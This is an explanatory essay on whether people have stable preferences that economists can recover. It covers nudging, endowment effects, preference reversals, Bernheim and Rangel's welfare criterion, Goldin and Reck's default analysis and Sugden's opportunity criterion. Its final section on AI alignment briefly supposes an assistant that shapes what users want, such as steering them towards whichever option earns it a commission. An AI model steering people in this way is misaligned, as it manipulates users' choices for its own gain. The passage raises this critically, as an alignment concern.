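Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that makes her customers best off, since she can't infer which one they want from choices that depend on the arrangement. To judge the arrangements by the customers' own standards, she needs to know what they would prefer regardless of the display.

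Infante and colleagues ask whether such a preference must exist. They describe Joe, an ordinary customer who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent, and would pay a little extra for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

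If SuperReasoner worked out that fruit was better, he would take the fruit wherever it stood. But his reasoning may not settle how much a few minutes' pleasure is worth against a small gain in health. He has Joe's feelings, so he is still drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices can then depend on the display, just as Joe's do. Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in economics or in the theory of rational choice, that there must be a single correct way to weigh pleasure against health.

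Herbert Simon had a similar doubt in 1955, when he allowed that a person's goals might have no common scale. With unlimited computing power, his job seeker could examine every job in the country, but she still could not calculate how many extra minutes of commuting a higher salary is worth.

Hausman also accepts that good reasoning may leave two options unranked. He thinks transitivity follows from the meaning of "more valuable", but that a person needs a complete ranking only if her preferences are to settle every choice. If full rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But the director wants to know what Joe prefers, and Joe has not invented such a preference, so the third premise would be false of him even if the second were true.

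People can also avoid money pumps without filling the gaps in their preferences. A person who refuses every trade can never lose money by trading in a circle. Yet no ranking of the goods explains her choices, since what she ends up with depends on what she started with.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues say that economists who purify preferences treat a person as if she had an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has a complete and consistent ranking, but the shell gives it poor information, does its calculations badly or fails to carry out its decisions. Infante and colleagues object that nobody explains how the inner agent forms its ranking. Psychologists can explain why a prominent cake gets more weight in Joe's decision without labelling one way of distributing his attention as correct.

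One possible defence appeals to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and identifies the reflective system as the rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later and seems to support the automatic system when the automatic system runs into difficulty. The reflective system may have no complete set of preferences of its own.

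Hausman answered that we can often tell what matters most to someone without imagining an agent inside him. On his view, if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *On the Econ within* with a fuller description of Joe. When he looks in the mirror and is not hungry, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures matter too and that people can stick to their resolutions too strictly. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self may not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

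This argument is strongest when a person is evenly divided. If Joe wanted the cake only during ten hungry minutes a day and disapproved of it the rest of the time, many people would side with the longer-lasting view. That would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a reasonable one. Infante and colleagues conclude only that there is no general reason to expect a stable ranking underneath choices that depend on the situation, so some people may still have one.

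*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which separates procedural rationality, concerning how someone reasons, from structural rationality, usually understood as coherence among a person's attitudes. An economist who relies on structural rationality can hold Joe to a standard of coherence without supposing that he contains an inner agent who reasons perfectly. But coherence alone can't determine what Joe prefers, because he would be coherent whether he always ranked fruit above cake or always ranked cake above fruit.

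### Answers that depend on the question

Experiments provide more direct evidence against a ready-made ranking. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second.

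The usual explanation is that people who have the mug think of giving it up as a loss, and losses weigh more than gains. Being given a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. An analyst who treats the extra weight on losses as a bias will settle on a figure near $3.12, but only because he has already decided that reluctance to part with a mug doesn't count.

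The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a similar problem with bets. Suppose Carla can have either a 90 per cent chance of $10 or a 10 per cent chance of $90, both worth $9 on average. She chooses the likely win, but when asked what each bet is worth to her, she says $8 for the likely win and $12 for the long shot. These figures are invented, but the pattern, known as preference reversal, is well established.

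| Method | Likely win | Long shot | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses one bet | Taken | Left | Likely win |
| She prices each bet | $8 | $12 | Long shot |

Infante and colleagues note that, for some kinds of options, choosing and pricing give systematically different answers, though neither method is obviously biased. Random error would not explain a difference that tends to go in the same direction. The difference probably arises because choosing and pricing use different mental operations. On this account, people construct an answer when asked rather than looking up a ranking stored in their heads, and the form of the question affects what they construct.

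Carla may have a true ranking that one of the methods distorts, as a defender of stored preferences could argue, but the observer would still need a reason to trust one method over the other. The evidence also does not show that people construct all their preferences. Carla would presumably prefer a 90 per cent chance of $10 to a 10 per cent chance of $10 under either method. Construction matters most when the options are good in different ways, which is also when an observer has the most to learn.

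People sometimes correct themselves in the way purification requires. Leonard Savage considered the two choices that make up the Allais paradox. In one, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the other, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate expected utility theory, which Savage had helped to establish.

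To resolve the conflict, he imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 should matter. Both choices then reduce to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million. He found he would not, so he reversed his preference in the second choice and said he had corrected an error.

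Savage endorsed the change himself, which is what Thaler and Sunstein's standard requires. Infante and colleagues reply that he had three conflicting inclinations and resolved the conflict by following the one he felt surest of. Another person who accepted the same theory might reflect in a different order and revise the other choice. Savage's reflection shows that someone committed to expected utility theory can settle on preferences that fit it, but not that he had those preferences all along.

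Sometimes a decision has to be made whether or not the person has preferences to recover. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, whose answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments are inconsistent. Bleichrodt and his colleagues propose fitting prospect theory to the answers, removing the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and using what remains to choose the treatment.

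Infante and colleagues deny that this uncovers the patient's real preferences. The survey stated the probabilities, so the patient's inconsistency isn't evidence of false beliefs about them. But they would accept the procedure as "regularisation", a way of tidying data to fit a model. An economist who models unemployment may have to assign one home address to a worker who has two, and needn't claim that the worker lives at only one. The doctor can likewise use a consistent ranking without claiming that the patient had it.

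### Counting only what choices agree on

Some economists try to do without the second and third premises. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel define what is better for a person directly in terms of her choices. They say that choices deserve respect in themselves, not because they reflect something else. As in the supermarket, x counts as better for her than y only if she never takes y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the options are presented. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of the presentation, such as the order of the options, the default and the time at which she chooses.

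Suppose that one person, Maya, values the mug at $3.12 when she chooses and at $7.12 when she sells.

| Options | She chooses between them | She has the mug and may sell it | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug or $2 | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| Mug or $4 | $4 | Mug | Unranked |
| Mug or $5 | $5 | Mug | Unranked |
| Mug or $8 | $8 | $8 | $8 |

Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the mug is better for Maya than $2 and worse than $8, but neither better nor worse than $4 or $5. This doesn't mean that she is indifferent between the mug and those sums. If she were indifferent between the mug and $4, then $5 would have to be better than the mug, since she always prefers $5 to $4.

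Tomas's holidays fit one of their examples. He never chooses Birch when Alder is available, and never chooses Cedar when Birch is available. By this criterion, Alder is better for him than Birch, and Birch is better than Cedar. Alder and Cedar are unranked, because he has chosen each when the other was available.

The relation is not transitive, but it can never form a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, the person could choose none of the three when all were available. An adviser who recommends only unambiguous improvements will therefore never lead her back to the option she started with.

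Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. Any criterion that ranks a pair theirs leaves unranked will sometimes imply that a person could have done better than the option she chose.

But the criterion may still leave too many options unranked to be useful. An economist who wants to know whether Maya gained by selling her mug for $5 gets no answer. Neither does the cafeteria director, because Joe sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if an analyst included every conceivable situation, the inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They reply that most theories of imperfect choice describe behaviour that is largely coherent. If Maya's two values for the mug were $5 and $5.10, only sums between them would be unranked against the mug, and the criterion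 would nearly match the ordinary one.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, provided he gives a reason. This brings back the problem they wanted to avoid. The mug is worth $3.12 to Maya if he leaves out the selling task and $7.12 if he leaves out the choosing task. The same problem arises when someone chooses one thing in advance and another at the last moment. One analyst may trust the advance choice because temptation was far away, and another may trust the later one because the chooser didn't appreciate what was on offer until then. Bernheim and Rangel say that the person's choices alone cannot settle this.

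The analyst must also decide what counts as an option. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that whether a choice breaks a rule of rationality depends on how the theorist divides the world into options. Infante and colleagues apply this to Joe, who may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things, in which case his choices are consistent. But if every detail of a situation were part of the option, no option would ever appear in two situations, and nobody could learn anything from comparing choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of the experience from features of the act of choosing. A car's colour is part of the option because it is the same whoever picks the car, while being asked to sell a mug is part of the presentation because it happens to the person choosing.

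Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti think economists should instead model the mental process that produced the choices. The customer who never goes beyond the supermarket's front aisle shows why, since Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gets her preference between two washing powders backwards. In *Introduction*, an essay on methods of modelling bounded rationality, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) report that Manzini and Mariotti would also use surveys and brain measurements to choose between models. They acknowledge that different models may fit the same choices and that a single model may have several interpretations. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that they never claimed to find the customer's preference. That reply would defend their definition but give her little reason to accept their advice.

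### People whom the default does not move

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires an observer to know what a person would choose under different presentations, but observers usually see each person choose under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about a group's preferences in that case. They call a feature of the presentation that affects choices but not preferences a "frame".

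Suppose an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent agree. When they have to opt out, 65 per cent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- the default doesn't change how much a customer likes either outcome;
- customers who face one default are comparable to those who face the other, as they would be if chance decided who faced which;
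- a customer who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefers it;
- the default never pushes anyone towards the opposite option.

Anyone who agrees when she has to opt in has gone against the default, so she would also agree if she had to opt out. This means that 40 per cent would always agree. By the same reasoning, the 35 per cent who opt out would always refuse. The remaining 25 per cent go along with the default. Among the 75 per cent whose choices don't depend on it,

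share who prefer to agree = 40 ÷ (40 + 35) = 53 per cent.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, 49.1 per cent joined the plan, and afterwards 85.9 per cent did. So the default made no difference to 63.2 per cent of employees, and 77.7 per cent of them preferred to join.

To say anything definite about the other 36.8 per cent, an economist has to assume something about how they differ from the rest.

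| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as the others | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have too little at stake to bother changing it | 56% | 69% |

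The data count against the assumption that the two groups are alike. Among employees with similar characteristics, the groups with fewer default-followers had a larger share who preferred to join. The last two assumptions are both plausible, and Goldin and Reck's estimates of what default-followers want differ by about 15 percentage points depending on which one is used. If some employees react against the default, the data show only that at least 35 per cent of the workforce prefers to join.

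An economist can reduce this uncertainty by making the default easier to resist. Suppose the internet company gives some customers a simpler form, and 45 per cent of them now agree when they have to opt in and 50 per cent when they have to opt out. The share whose choices don't depend on the default rises from 75 to 95 per cent, while the share who would always agree rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Only a quarter of the additional 20 per cent therefore prefer to agree. The economist has learned this without assuming that these customers resemble the others, but he must still assume that the simpler form changed how they decided and not what they wanted.

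Consistency across frames doesn't guarantee that a choice is right. An employee who refuses the pension under both defaults may do so because she always gives too little weight to the future, and Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would then misidentify her preferences. Ines, who stops at the first café that is good enough, would also choose a over b under any frame that left the cafés in the same order.

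The method also doesn't show that people who follow the default have a preference. Goldin and Reck note that an economist who thinks they have none can stop at 77.7 per cent. An economist who goes on to estimate what the whole workforce wants assumes that each default-follower has a preference that her choice didn't reveal. That assumption is more plausible for someone who never opened the form than for someone who read it carefully and still couldn't decide.

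### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of the inner rational agent, would stop judging policies by whether people get what they prefer. His "opportunity criterion" values what people are able to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. Collins's review, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A utilitarian economist advises a planner who wants to make people as well off as possible, while a contractarian looks for arrangements that people could each agree to from their own point of view.

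Under Sugden's approach, a cafeteria offers Joe more if it sells both cake and fruit than if it sells only fruit, and nobody needs to find out which he really prefers. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on the situation may still want public officials to respect those choices. Joe may know that the display influences him and still not want the director to decide what he eats.

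The criterion is less helpful when the options stay the same. The director has to put something at the front, and Joe can buy the same food under either arrangement. The criterion also seems to give the wrong result in cases of temptation. Beth takes the long road to lunch because she knows she would give in to donuts on the short one, and she might be glad if the roadside shop closed. A defender could reply that the long road is an opportunity too, and that people who want to avoid temptation should be free to do so. That is a good reply while there is a long road, but if every road passes a donut shop, Beth might want fewer options, and the defender would have to decide whether to respect that wish or keep her options open.

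The doctor with an unconscious patient also cannot offer more opportunities instead. Someone has to choose the treatment, and a reasonable choice depends on some view of what the patient would want.

### Preferences as a target for AI systems

AI developers face a similar choice between serving a person's preferences and using another standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for AI systems. Zhi-Xuan had earlier helped build the program that inferred which gem an agent in a maze wanted. In that work, the agent was known to have one of a short list of goals.

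*Constructive Alignment* (2026) bases its objection on the evidence that people construct preferences. If someone forms a preference while talking to an AI system, the system has helped to produce the preference that it then satisfies. Suppose a man who has never considered whether he prefers the sea or the mountains asks an assistant to plan his holiday. He chooses the sea because the assistant shows him beaches first, but he would have chosen the mountains if it had shown him those first. Either way, the assistant gives him what he asks for. *Constructive Alignment* points out that testing whether a system satisfies the preferences people express therefore can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want.

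Requiring the assistant to satisfy only the preferences people had before the conversation would protect someone who already loved the mountains from an assistant trying to sell him a beach holiday, but it would not protect this man, who had no such preference. A better defence of preferences is that he may have some about how the assistant influences him. He may not care whether he goes to the sea or the mountains, but still firmly prefer an assistant that shows him both fairly to one that steers him towards whichever earns it a commission. The preference he states between these assistants could also depend on how someone asks him, and the developers can find out by asking in several ways.
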